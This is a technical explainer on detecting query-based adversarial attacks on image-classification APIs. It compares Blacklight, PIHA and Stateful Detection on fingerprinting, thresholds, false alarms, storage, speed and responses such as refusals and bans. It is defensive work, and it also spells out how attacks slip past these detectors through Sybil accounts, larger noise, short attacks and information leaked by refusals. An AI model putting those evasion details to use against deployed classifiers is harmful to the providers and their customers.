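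Blacklight then writes all the rounded values in one row and slides a window along it. In a CIFAR-10 image, the first window covers values 1 to 20, the second covers values 2 to 21, and so on. The image has 3,072 values, so there are $3{,}072 - 20 + 1 = 3{,}053$ windows.

Next, it hashes each window and a secret salt (a random value that the provider chooses) with SHA-3, a standard cryptographic hash function. The output is a 32-byte number that looks random. The same window always gives the same number, but changing even one value in the window gives a completely different number. Attackers who don't know the salt can't calculate the fingerprints of their own images.

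Finally, Blacklight sorts the 3,053 numbers and keeps the top 50. Because the numbers look random, this amounts to picking 50 windows at random. But two nearly identical images produce mostly the same numbers, so the detector picks mostly the same windows from both.

Suppose an attacker changes one value enough to alter its rounded value. That value lies in at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so at least 99.3% of the hashes stay the same. On average, about 49.7 of the 50 hashes in the original fingerprint are unchanged. Slightly fewer will match, because a new hash sometimes displaces an old one from the top 50, but the number of matches stays far above 25.

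Li and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability of a match for larger changes. Let $N$ be the number of hashes before the selection, $D$ the number that differ between the two images, $S = 50$ the size of the fingerprint and $T = 25$ the threshold. The probability that the two images match is at most

$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}.$$

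This is the probability of getting more than 25 unchanged hashes in a random draw of 50. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 44% if half the hashes differ and less than one in a million if 80% differ. The fingerprint therefore separates very similar images from all others quite sharply.

Blacklight detects only very close copies. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by one brightness level out of 255, about 2.4% of the rounded values change, about 62% of the windows stay intact and roughly 30 hashes match. If every value moves by two levels, fewer than 20 match. This keeps false alarms low, since two separate photographs of the same cup differ by far more, but it also makes Blacklight rely on attacks taking very small steps.

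### Finding a match among all customers

Blacklight keeps an index that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries whose fingerprints contain it, so it doesn't have to compare a new fingerprint with every stored one. When a query arrives, Blacklight looks up its 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. If query 8,214 appears 43 times, the new query shares 43 hashes with it and Blacklight raises an alarm. An ordinary image usually produces few matches.

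The first query of an attack has no earlier attack query to match, but the second can trigger an alarm, even if it comes from another account. A customer who sends the same photograph twice can also trigger an alarm, because an exact copy shares all 50 hashes.

Li and colleagues recommend that the provider refuse each flagged query but leave the account open, so that an honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. The provider can also choose a new hash salt when it clears the store. It can't easily change the salt at any other time, because new fingerprints would no longer match the stored ones.

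Most settings can stay the same for different kinds of image. Li and colleagues changed only the window length, raising it from 20 to 50 values for ImageNet and MNIST. ImageNet images are larger, and MNIST images, which show handwritten digits, have large black areas where short windows from different digits would be identical. A longer window reduces both false alarms and query coverage.

In tests of the other settings, coverage rose as the rounding became coarser, up to a step of 50, and then levelled off for most attacks. False alarms became noticeable near a step of 100, and also rose when the fingerprint had fewer than about 20 hashes.

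### Blacklight against unmodified attacks

Li and colleagues first tested Blacklight in 2020 on five attacks and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. They ran each attack on 100 images per dataset (50 for ImageNet) and stopped each run at 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected every attack. The table gives its query coverage, with the average number of queries before the first alarm in brackets.

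| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | 99.4% (2) | 98.7% (2) | 98.4% (2) | 97.6% (3) |
| NES, label-only | 98.9% (2) | 98.0% (3) | 98.4% (2) | 95.2% (6) |
| ECO | 99.9% (2) | 100.0% (2) | 99.6% (2) | 99.9% (2) |
| HopSkipJump | 98.3% (6) | 98.3% (6) | 96.4% (6) | 98.3% (7) |
| Boundary | 61.6% (19) | 64.0% (22) | 68.8% (28) | 94.9% (48) |

Blacklight raised its first alarm within 2 to 7 queries on average for four of the five attacks, and it flagged at least 95% of their queries. For the Boundary attack, it took 19 to 48 queries to raise an alarm and flagged only 62% to 69% of the queries on the three smaller datasets.

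The 2020 paper slightly overstates how quickly Blacklight detects attacks. It claims that Blacklight always raised an alarm within 1% of the queries that the median attack needed, but 28 queries is 1.3% of the 2,076 that the median Boundary attack took on CIFAR-10. The difference matters little in practice, since 28 queries is still early in the attack.

The 2022 tests were larger, with eight attacks and 1,000 images per dataset (500 for ImageNet). Blacklight again detected every attack. Its coverage was at least 96.8% for the seven attacks other than Boundary. For Boundary, coverage was 95.1% on ImageNet but about 64% on each of the three smaller datasets, so the low coverage in the earlier tests was not due to their smaller sample.

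Li and colleagues put this down to the attack's slow approach from a distant starting image, so Blacklight catches it mainly in the later stages. In line with this, coverage rose to 70–76% on the smaller datasets when they let the attack run for up to a million queries.

The length of the attack doesn't explain why coverage was so much higher on ImageNet. In the main 2022 tests, the Boundary attack took an average of 67,356 queries on ImageNet, fewer than on MNIST (85,467) or GTSRB (76,643). A provider shouldn't assume that the ImageNet result will hold for its own images just because they are large.

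On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack used an average of 6,082 queries, and at 64.4% coverage the model would answer about 2,200 of them. Even with those answers, the attack failed when Li and colleagues refused the flagged queries.

Most of the eight attacks are also closely related to others. HopSkipJump and two of the three attacks added in 2022, QEBA and Policy-Driven, are improved versions of Boundary, and two others are variants of NES. Only two of the eight use confidence scores. The eight do not include the Square Attack, which can succeed in a few dozen queries.

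In 2020, Li and colleagues simulated short attacks by keeping only 50 evenly spaced queries from each recording of their five attacks. Blacklight still detected 89% of the shortened Boundary attacks and all of the others. With only 10 queries left, its detection rate was 91% or more for three attacks but 48% for Boundary and 31% for label-only NES. However, a real attack that needs only 10 queries might choose them differently.

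Blacklight can also protect models that classify text. Li and colleagues replaced each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rounded and hashed the numbers as before. They tested this on film reviews with three attacks that change words until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Blacklight raised an alarm by the second query on average and flagged at least 99.7% of the attack queries. It also flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews, compared with less than 0.1% of the test images in the main experiments.

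### PIHA and perceptual hashes

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses perceptual image hashes as summaries, which are designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits a picture. Blacklight has to split the image into thousands of windows first because it uses SHA-3, whose output changes completely after any edit.

A simple perceptual hash called dhash, for example, shrinks a picture to a grey grid of 9 × 8 squares and compares each square with its neighbour to the right. It writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. The detector compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their hashes. A tiny change to every pixel hardly affects the average brightness of a square, so the hashes of two consecutive queries from an attack will usually differ in very few bits.

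Like Blacklight, PIHA looks for the earlier query most similar to a new query and can refuse the new one if the similarity passes a threshold. Its perceptual hash lets it recognise an image after larger edits than Blacklight's fingerprint tolerates.

However, perceptual hashes can treat different photographs as copies. When Li and colleagues tried dhash as a detector, it flagged more than 10% of ordinary Flickr photographs and 67% of frames from ordinary videos. On similar collections, Blacklight flagged 0.37% of photographs and 1.74% of video frames. The rates for dhash don't carry over to PIHA, which has a different design, but any perceptual hash needs testing on the provider's own traffic.

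This matters for companies that already use perceptual hashes to find copyrighted or illegal images and might want to reuse the same software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, to detect attacks. Li and colleagues couldn't test PhotoDNA because it is proprietary, but they expect it to have the same problem, since it is designed to recognise images even after considerable alteration.

### Storage

For each query, Stateful Detection stores a summary of 256 numbers, which takes 512 bytes at two bytes per number. Chen and colleagues calculated the storage needed for a customer who sends 1,800 images a minute, the default limit for Google Cloud Vision, for 100 hours. The summaries of those 10.8 million images would take 5.5 GB, which would have cost about $0.14 a month to store at Google's 2019 prices.

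A Blacklight fingerprint is about three times larger, at 1,600 bytes (50 hashes of 32 bytes each). The 2020 paper gives the right formula but prints the result as 160 bytes, which the 2022 version corrects to 1.6 KB. Both versions give 2 GB as the space needed for a million queries, which fits the larger figure, since the fingerprints alone would take 1.6 GB and the index needs some additional space.

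Blacklight would need about 17 GB for the same 10.8 million images. This is still small for a server, but Blacklight has to store the queries of all customers together. Li and colleagues give the load on Facebook's content moderation as 300 million images a day, based on a 2012 figure. At that rate, one day's fingerprints would take 480 GB.

A provider could probably shrink the fingerprint to 400 bytes by storing only 8 bytes of each hash. Two different windows would very rarely share the same 8 bytes, and a false alarm would need 26 such coincidences between the same two images.

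### Speed

Li and colleagues measured both detectors on the same desktop computer with a million stored CIFAR-10 queries. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a new query, and Stateful Detection took 12 seconds. Blacklight's time did not change as the number of stored queries grew, while Stateful Detection's time grew in proportion to that number.

The test put all the queries into one account, but Chen and colleagues meant their detector to keep a separate store for each account, which would make most searches much shorter. Searches would still be too slow for a very busy customer if the time keeps growing in proportion to the size of the store. A store of 10.8 million queries would then need more than two minutes for each new image, and the customer in the storage example sends 30 images a second.

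Better software could reduce the 12 seconds considerably. Comparing a new summary with a million others takes about 256 million subtractions and multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Vector databases are even faster because they search only the most promising part of the store, though they can occasionally miss a close neighbour. The measured difference between the two detectors therefore partly reflects how Li and colleagues ran Stateful Detection.

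The 4 to 8 milliseconds for Blacklight apply only to images of 32 × 32 pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 150,479 windows, 49 times as many, and Blacklight hashes all of them. With a graphics card, Li and colleagues cut the time 20-fold, to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet. This implies about 400 milliseconds for an ImageNet image without the card, a delay many customers would notice.

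Blacklight spends 99% of its time on hashing rather than searching, according to the 2022 paper, although the 2020 version claimed the opposite. A provider can therefore speed it up by moving the window several values at a time, so there are fewer windows to hash. With steps of 25 values, an ImageNet image has about 6,000 windows instead of 150,479. Li and colleagues found that larger steps had little effect on coverage or false alarms.

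A large provider would have to run its own speed tests. Li and colleagues tested at most a million stored queries, and a single customer at Google Cloud's default limit would send that many in a little over nine hours. A store for all customers would soon be too large or too busy for one machine. Blacklight's index is easy to divide because each machine can hold a different range of hashes, but the detector would then have to look up each query's hashes on several machines before adding up the matches.

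## Setting the alarm threshold without blocking ordinary customers

A stateful detector whose threshold is set to catch more attack queries also flags more ordinary ones. The right setting depends on what ordinary customers send and how badly an alarm affects them.

Raising the threshold has opposite effects in the two main designs. It causes more alarms in Stateful Detection, which measures the distance between queries, and fewer in Blacklight, which counts the hashes that queries share.

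### Thresholds in the two main designs

Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would give a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images they used to set the threshold.

They note that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples accepted a false-positive rate of about 5%, but warn that a real service may need less than 0.1%. A service that closed an account at each alarm, as in their design, almost certainly would. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer sending 1,800 images a minute, the default limit for Google Cloud Vision, would trigger a false alarm every 33 seconds on average.

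The false-alarm rate could also be higher for new images. Chen and colleagues set the threshold on the same images they had used to train the encoder, and that training pushed different images apart. Images the encoder has never seen may lie closer together.

Li and colleagues set Blacklight's default threshold at 25 shared hashes, which kept false positives below 0.1% on their test images. They expect any moderate threshold to work reasonably well. A provider that wants a particular false positive rate can measure how many hashes differ between the model's training images and set the threshold accordingly.

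They also tried a lower threshold of 15 on CIFAR-10, against attackers who accept larger changes to the image. The two variants of NES and ECO triggered an alarm in every run at both thresholds. The table gives the detection rates for the other two attacks, with 20 runs per setting.

| Attack | Threshold | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
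| Boundary | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 25 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| HopSkipJump | 15 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% |

At the largest budget, the lower threshold caught 19 of 20 Boundary attacks instead of 8, but it made no difference to HopSkipJump. The improvement for HopSkipJump at 0.15 was only three runs, which could be due to chance.

In exchange, the false positive rate rose from almost zero to 0.74%. Li and colleagues call this a small increase, but for a customer sending 1,800 images a minute it means about 19,000 false alarms a day. An attack also counts as detected after a single alarm, so the detection rates don't show how many more of its queries the lower threshold would block. A provider worried only about changes of up to 0.1 would gain nothing from the lower threshold in this test.

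### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider receives a million queries, 10 of which belong to an attack. If a detector catches 98% of attack queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones, it will flag about 10 attack queries and 1,000 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of all queries that belong to attacks, $c$ is the query coverage and $\alpha$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

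$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

The table gives this share for the same detector as attacks become rarer.

| Attack queries | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Laboratory tests tend to be near the top of this table. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li and colleagues (a different team from Blacklight's) used a mix with 1% attack queries to imitate real conditions, and 98% of their detector's alarms were correct. Its average coverage was 96% and its false positive rate was 0.04%. At those rates, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct if 10 queries in a million were attacks.

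The number of false alarms hardly depends on whether there is an attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a Google Cloud project that sends 1,800 ordinary images a minute would raise about 2,600 false alarms a day. If 10 queries in a million are attack queries, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for half of all alarms to be right.

Confirming such a low rate takes a large test. If a detector raises no alarms on $n$ independent ordinary images, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 images without an alarm. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so even if a detector raises no alarms on it, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or nearly 800 false alarms a day for the same project.

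Long attacks are easier to spot than these figures suggest, because their alarms come in groups. At 98% coverage, the median HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet would produce about 12,400 alarms, all for variants of one photograph. A provider that counts alarms per image or per account could notice such a group even among 2,600 scattered false alarms. A Square Attack that succeeds after 31 queries would be much harder to spot.

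### False alarms grow with the store

A false positive rate holds only for a store of about the size the researchers used. Blacklight compares each new image with every image in the store, so each one adds a chance of a false match.

Suppose an ordinary image has a 1 in 10 million chance of matching any one stored image. The chance of at least one match is then 0.1% against 10,000 stored images and about 10% against a million. This calculation treats the chances as independent, which overstates the increase if the false matches mostly come from a few groups of similar pictures. But a false-match rate measured on a test set of 10,000 images still underestimates the rate for a store that holds a day of queries from all customers.

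Stateful Detection has a similar problem within each account. As the store grows, the average distance from an ordinary image to its 50 nearest neighbours falls. A threshold that suits 50,000 stored images will flag more than 0.1% of a busy customer's queries once the store holds millions.

### Ordinary queries that look alike

Another weakness of shuffled test images is that nearly all of them show different scenes. Real customers send consecutive video frames, stills from a security camera, retries of failed uploads, and several edited versions of one photograph. Many of these are near-duplicates, so the detector will flag them.

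In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li and colleagues measured false alarms on YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of people. They picked 100 videos at random, sent every frame as a query, and repeated the test ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%. Li and colleagues explain that when nothing in a video moves for a second, a frame is almost identical to the closest earlier query.

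Blacklight's developers had reported a rate of only 1.74% for frames from ordinary videos. The difference probably comes from how much changes between frames. A provider whose customers send every frame from a fixed camera should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

Security cameras gave even worse results. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, assembled 100 sequences of each type, each 50 queries long, and counted how many Blacklight flagged as attacks. They tested Blacklight with its default settings and with the settings they had found, by searching, to give the highest overall accuracy.

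| Type of sequence | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Random photographs | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

The default settings caught every attack but also flagged almost every sequence of harmless camera stills. The tuned version raised no false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. It rounds pixel values more finely, so small differences between two images change more of the hashes, whether the images are stills or attack queries. Neither setting suits a customer with fixed cameras. Lee and colleagues' own detector, which also checks how the model's confidence scores change over time, made no errors on these sequences.

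If a single flagged query is enough to flag a sequence, the 18 flagged sequences of random ImageNet photographs imply a false positive rate of about 0.4% per image, even though each sequence contained only 50 images. This is surprising because Blacklight's developers had measured less than 0.1% on the whole ImageNet test set. Differences in how the two teams ran Blacklight may explain the gap.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues report an average "false positive rate" of 42% for default Blacklight on ImageNet, in a test that mixed attack queries with photographs and camera stills. They define this as the share of flagged queries that were not part of an attack, so it would mean that 42% of the alarms were wrong, not that Blacklight flagged 42% of ordinary queries. But they define the true positive rate as the remaining share of flagged queries and report it as 91%, so the two rates add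 up to 133% when they should total 100%. The counts of flagged sequences are clearer evidence.

Neither team tested Stateful Detection on video. The method averages the distance from a query to its 50 nearest neighbours, so a customer who sends one picture twice does not set off the alarm, but a fixed camera that sends 30 frames a second would supply 50 close neighbours in under two seconds.

Stateful Detection is meant to recognise rotated, cropped and brightened copies of an image, so a photo-editing app that sends dozens of versions of one picture could trigger an alarm. Blacklight does not flag most edits that change the whole picture, because even a slight brightening alters most of the hashes. It is more likely to flag local edits. For example, if a shop adds a 40 × 40 pixel logo to a 224 × 224 product photograph, only about 4% of the windows change, and about 48 of the 50 hashes will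 still match.

False alarms caused by retries are the easiest to prevent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, an attacker learns nothing new by sending an exact copy. The provider can use an ordinary hash of the whole image to recognise exact copies from the same account, then return the earlier answer without raising an alarm.

The overall false positive rate can be low even when some customers trigger false alarms often. Suppose 1% of a provider's traffic is video, and Blacklight flags 31.68% of the video queries and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.4%, but the video customers get three quarters of the false alarms. If the provider refuses flagged queries, nearly a third of those customers' queries go unanswered.

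### The trade-off as a mathematical limit

Researchers have mostly chosen similarity measures and thresholds by trial and error. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to find the best performance a detector could achieve at a given false positive rate.

The analysis begins with a toy detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Ordinary images are spread evenly in this model, which is the best case for the defender. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each pixel value of an image.

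An attack query escapes detection if the noise pushes even one value into the next rounding step. For an image with 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can flag at most 82% of attack queries when $\beta$ is 0.125 of a step, and at most 7% when $\beta$ is 0.15 of a step. These figures correct the printed formula, which uses the probability that the noise pushes every value out of its step, rather than at least one, and gives a limit of almost 100% in both cases. A detector therefore shouldn't require a perfect match, and Blacklight needs only 26 of 50 hashes to agree.

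The main result covers a broader class of detectors. Write $H$ for the function that turns an image into its summary, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The detector raises an alarm if the summary of a new query lies within distance $\tau$ of an earlier one. Hooda and colleagues assume that there are two positive constants, $K_L$ and $K_U$, such that for any two images

$$K_L\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \|H(x_1) - H(x_2)\| \le K_U\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

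So $K_L$ is the least that the summary can stretch the distance between two images, and $K_U$ is the most. The attacker again adds random noise to an image. The share of these attack queries that the detector flags, $\alpha^{det}$, then satisfies

$$\alpha^{det} \le \frac{\gamma\!\left(d/2,\; R^2/(2\beta^2)\right)}{\Gamma(d/2)}, \quad \text{where} \quad R = \frac{K_U\,M_D}{K_L\,(1-\alpha^{fp})}.$$

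Here $d$ is the number of values in an image, $M_D$ is the average distance between two ordinary images, and $\alpha^{fp}$ is the probability that two ordinary images trigger an alarm. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function, which is the same integral over only part of its range. Together they give the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than $R$.

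The detector can flag an attack query only if the noise is no longer than $\tau/K_L$, because longer noise always moves the summary by more than $\tau$. The threshold $\tau$ can't be higher than $K_U M_D/(1-\alpha^{fp})$, because a higher one would flag too many pairs of ordinary images. Substituting the second limit into the first gives $R$, which completes the proof.

The limit falls when the attacker adds more noise or when ordinary images are more alike. It rises with the false positive rate and with $K_U/K_L$, the ratio of the most to the least that the summary stretches distances.

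For real attacks, however, the limit is too loose to be useful. The attacker's noise has a length of about $\beta\sqrt{d}$, and $R$ can never be smaller than $M_D$, so the formula rules out good detection only when attack queries are at least about as far apart as two ordinary images. On ImageNet, consecutive queries from known attacks are 20 to 380 times closer than that. At those distances the limit is almost 100%, even with no false alarms.

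The assumptions are also hard to meet. If $H$ gives two different images the same summary, $K_L$ must be zero and the limit disappears. This happens with Blacklight and PIHA, whose summaries are discrete, and must happen with any continuous summary that contains fewer numbers than the image, such as Stateful Detection's 256-number summary. $\alpha^{fp}$ also refers to a single pair of images, whereas a real detector compares each query with everything in its store.

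The experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more useful to a provider. They measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA on a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. For PIHA on ImageNet, they extrapolated from 100,000 images. They then added noise to 100 images and tried many thresholds. A higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and more noise worsened this trade-off. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise level $\beta$ exceeded 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

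More noise also weakens the attack. In the same experiments, Hooda and colleagues' gradient estimates were less accurate with a larger $\beta$, so following them did less to push the model towards a mistake.

The ratio $K_U/K_L$ is a helpful idea for choosing a similarity measure, but an unreliable score. A good measure magnifies the differences between customers' pictures and shrinks the differences between attack queries. A measure that did the reverse would be useless but could have the same ratio. Hooda and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images and noisy copies of them to estimate how much each detector stretches distances. The results varied more for PIHA, which also detected more attack queries at the same false positive rate. But every pair was an image and its noisy copy, so the estimate doesn't show how either measure treats two pictures from ordinary customers.

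A provider can check whether a similarity threshold would separate ordinary customers from attackers. It can compare the similarity scores for pairs of pictures that its customers sent close together with the scores for pairs of queries from known attacks. If the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold will separate them, and the provider needs a different measure or other evidence.

### Measuring false alarms on real traffic

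No published study appears to have measured these detectors' false positive rates on a commercial API's traffic. The tests of Stateful Detection, Blacklight and PIHA all used public collections of images and videos. The "real-world scenarios" tests in *Query Provenance Analysis* also use public images, mixed with attack queries.

A provider can choose a threshold by first running the detector on its own traffic for a few weeks without acting on the alarms. The detector's store of past queries should be as full as it would be in normal use, since a new store produces fewer false alarms. The provider can then work from the number of false alarms it can accept. If it receives 2.6 million images a day and can accept 26 false alarms a day, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and can find the matching threshold from its logs. Running known attacks at that threshold will show how many of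 their queries the detector misses.

The provider should also look at the false-alarm rate for each customer. If a few customers with cameras cause most of the false alarms, it can give them a looser threshold and keep a strict one for everybody else. Before doing so, it should check that their traffic looks like video, because an attacker could ask for the same exception.

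## Choosing the response to an alarm and testing it against persistent attackers

An alarm protects the model only if the provider acts on it. The provider can close the account, refuse the query, slow the account down, ask for proof of identity or return a misleading answer. These responses differ in how much they hurt a wrongly flagged customer and in how well they work against an attacker with many accounts.

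| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer | What it assumes about Sybil accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account | Loses the whole service | New accounts are expensive |
| Refuse the query | Loses one answer | Nothing, if the store covers all accounts |
| Slow the account down | Waits longer | The attacker has few accounts |
| Check identity | Loses time and has to share personal details | False identities are expensive |
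| Return a misleading answer | Gets a wrong answer without knowing it | Nothing, if the store covers all accounts |

### Closing the account

Closing accounts works only if new ones are hard for the attacker to open, and researchers make different assumptions about this. Chen and colleagues assume that each account costs the attacker something, while Li and colleagues assume that the attacker already has plenty. *Query Provenance Analysis*, by the other team of Li and colleagues, treats the cost of switching accounts as negligible.

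The evidence that attackers can get accounts cheaply is weak. To show that attackers often use Sybil accounts, the 2020 version of *Blacklight* cites a study of fake accounts on social networks and a news article about people with several online identities. Social network accounts are usually free, so neither source is strong evidence about an API that requires a payment card.

Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can use several accounts to evade any detector that monitors each account separately, including Boundary Detection. Boundary Detection flags accounts that send many images close to the model's decision boundary. They add that an attacker who can send such images is probably already close to success.

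Bans also require an extremely low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1% per image, a customer who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. If honest customers each send 10,000 images and the provider is willing to ban one in a thousand of them, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 10 million per image. To confirm that rate, it would have to test about 30 million ordinary images without an alarm.

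With Stateful Detection, waiting for several alarms before closing an account helps the attacker a lot, because the detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. A provider that waits for ten alarms allows at least 510 queries per account.

### Refusing the query

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to refuse flagged queries because refusing them doesn't depend on finding or removing Sybil accounts. Refusal works only if the detector flags a large share of the attack's queries, since the attacker can use every answer that gets through.

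An honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm, but sending the image again won't help. Its fingerprint will still match the same earlier query, so Blacklight will refuse it until the provider clears the stored fingerprints, which may take a day or two. A provider that refuses queries therefore needs another way to handle wrongly flagged images, such as staff review.

A provider can combine refusals and bans by refusing each flagged query and closing or reviewing an account only after, say, 20 alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 varied images would trigger one false alarm on average and would almost never reach 20. An unmodified HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, with 96% coverage, would reach 20 within about 30 queries. Customers who send video could reach 20 just as quickly, so a person should look at the images before the provider closes the account.

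### Slowing the account down or checking identity

A delay is gentler than a refusal because the customer still gets the answer. Suppose the provider delays the answer to each flagged query by ten seconds. The median HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet would trigger about 12,400 delays and take at least 34 hours if it sent one query at a time. An ordinary customer would wait ten seconds for about one image in a thousand.

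Slowing an account down delays an attack, but the attacker eventually gets every answer. Many of the random probes in one step of an attack don't depend on each other's answers, so an attacker with several accounts could send them at the same time and avoid most of the delay. Slowing an account down is mainly useful while the provider decides what else to do.

Identity checks make each new account more expensive and let an honest customer regain service. Providers can wait for an alarm before asking for one, which spares most customers the trouble. But a company whose software sends images overnight could lose hours of service before anyone sees the request for identification. The check also fails if the attacker can cheaply buy or borrow other people's identities.

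### Returning misleading answers

Li and colleagues considered sending attackers carefully biased answers, perhaps to help identify them, but decided against it. The provider would need more computing power, and it would have to track what it had told each attacker and avoid giving a useful answer by accident.

Returning a false label is the most dangerous response for a wrongly flagged customer. A shop may publish the false label it gets for a photograph, whereas it would know from an error message that it had no label.

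Some defences avoid having to identify attackers by changing the answers for everyone. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022, a different team from the one behind Stateful Detection) alters the model's confidence scores to mislead score-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, under the Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the defended model classified 80.59% of images correctly, compared with 67.44% for a model trained on adversarial examples.

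According to Chen et al., the method does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it makes the confidence scores a better guide to how often the model is right. It could complement a detector, since the Square Attack can succeed in fewer queries than some detectors need to react. It does not protect against attacks that use only the predicted label.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, instead add random noise to every query before the model classifies it. They found in a theoretical analysis that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the attacker's own random changes. An attacker can therefore respond by making larger changes, which also makes the queries less alike. A provider that combines random noise with a similarity detector should test them together, because the noise could lead attackers to send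 queries that the detector is more likely to miss.

### What a visible response reveals

When a provider refuses a query or closes an account, the attacker learns that the detector found the latest query too similar to earlier ones. Each refusal reveals a little about the detector's threshold, which an adaptive attacker can use to adjust later queries.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could learn about their secret encoder from when each account is closed. The best attack strategy they considered would reveal about 5.6 bits per account, enough to identify one of about 50 equally likely possibilities. They expect an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough to defeat the encoder.

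They propose delayed bans to reduce this further. In one version, the provider closes a flagged account only when its query count reaches the next power of two, so an account that triggers an alarm at query 70 would stay open until query 128. If no account sends more than about a million queries, there are only 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the attacker may get answers to nearly twice as many queries per account, and so might need only half as many accounts.

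Another version spaces the closing points 10% apart, starting at 50 queries. The attacker then gets at most 10% more answers from each account. Chen and colleagues estimate that their strongest attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97. Each closure reveals at most 6.7 bits, compared with at most 20 bits if the provider closed accounts immediately.

A delay suits bans much better than refusals. A provider that refuses individual queries must decide on each one before answering, because it can't take the answer back. The attacker therefore sees the detector's decision at once.

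### Why the response decides which measure matters

The 2022 version of *Blacklight* describes an attack of 328 queries against Stateful Detection. The detector flagged 6 of them, and the model's answers to the other 322 were enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker loses six accounts if the provider closes an account after each alarm, but 1.8% of the answers if it only refuses the flagged queries.

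A provider that closes accounts should therefore count the alarms in a completed attack, while one that refuses queries needs to know query coverage and whether the attack still succeeds.

Stateful Detection can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, a limit that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also describes. This keeps its coverage just under 2%, however well it recognises similar images.

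Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Their simulated attackers continued after each alarm, up to a limit of 100,000 queries per attack. The last column of the table comes from their larger 2022 test without a defence.

| Attack | Coverage, Stateful Detection | Coverage, Blacklight | Success, Stateful Detection | Success, Blacklight | Success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
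| NES, query-limited | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| NES, label-only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% | 89% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% | 95% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% | 89% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Stateful Detection and Blacklight both detected the attacks before they succeeded. But against attackers with unlimited accounts, Stateful Detection lowered success rates by only 0 to 13 percentage points, leaving them between 78% and 100%. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded.

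Blacklight's own developers ran this comparison, and it tests Stateful Detection on a task it was not designed for. Chen and colleagues intended the provider to respond by closing accounts.

The same results look better for Stateful Detection when measured in accounts. Multiplying its coverage by the median number of queries without a defence gives about 14 lost accounts for ECO, 16 for HopSkipJump and 84 for label-only NES. Whether that would deter attackers depends on the price of an account.

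The comparison also doesn't show how well Stateful Detection would work if it refused flagged queries and kept its store after each alarm. That version would probably have much higher coverage. Li and colleagues argue from their own speed measurements that it would be too slow for a busy service.

### Adaptive attacks on Stateful Detection

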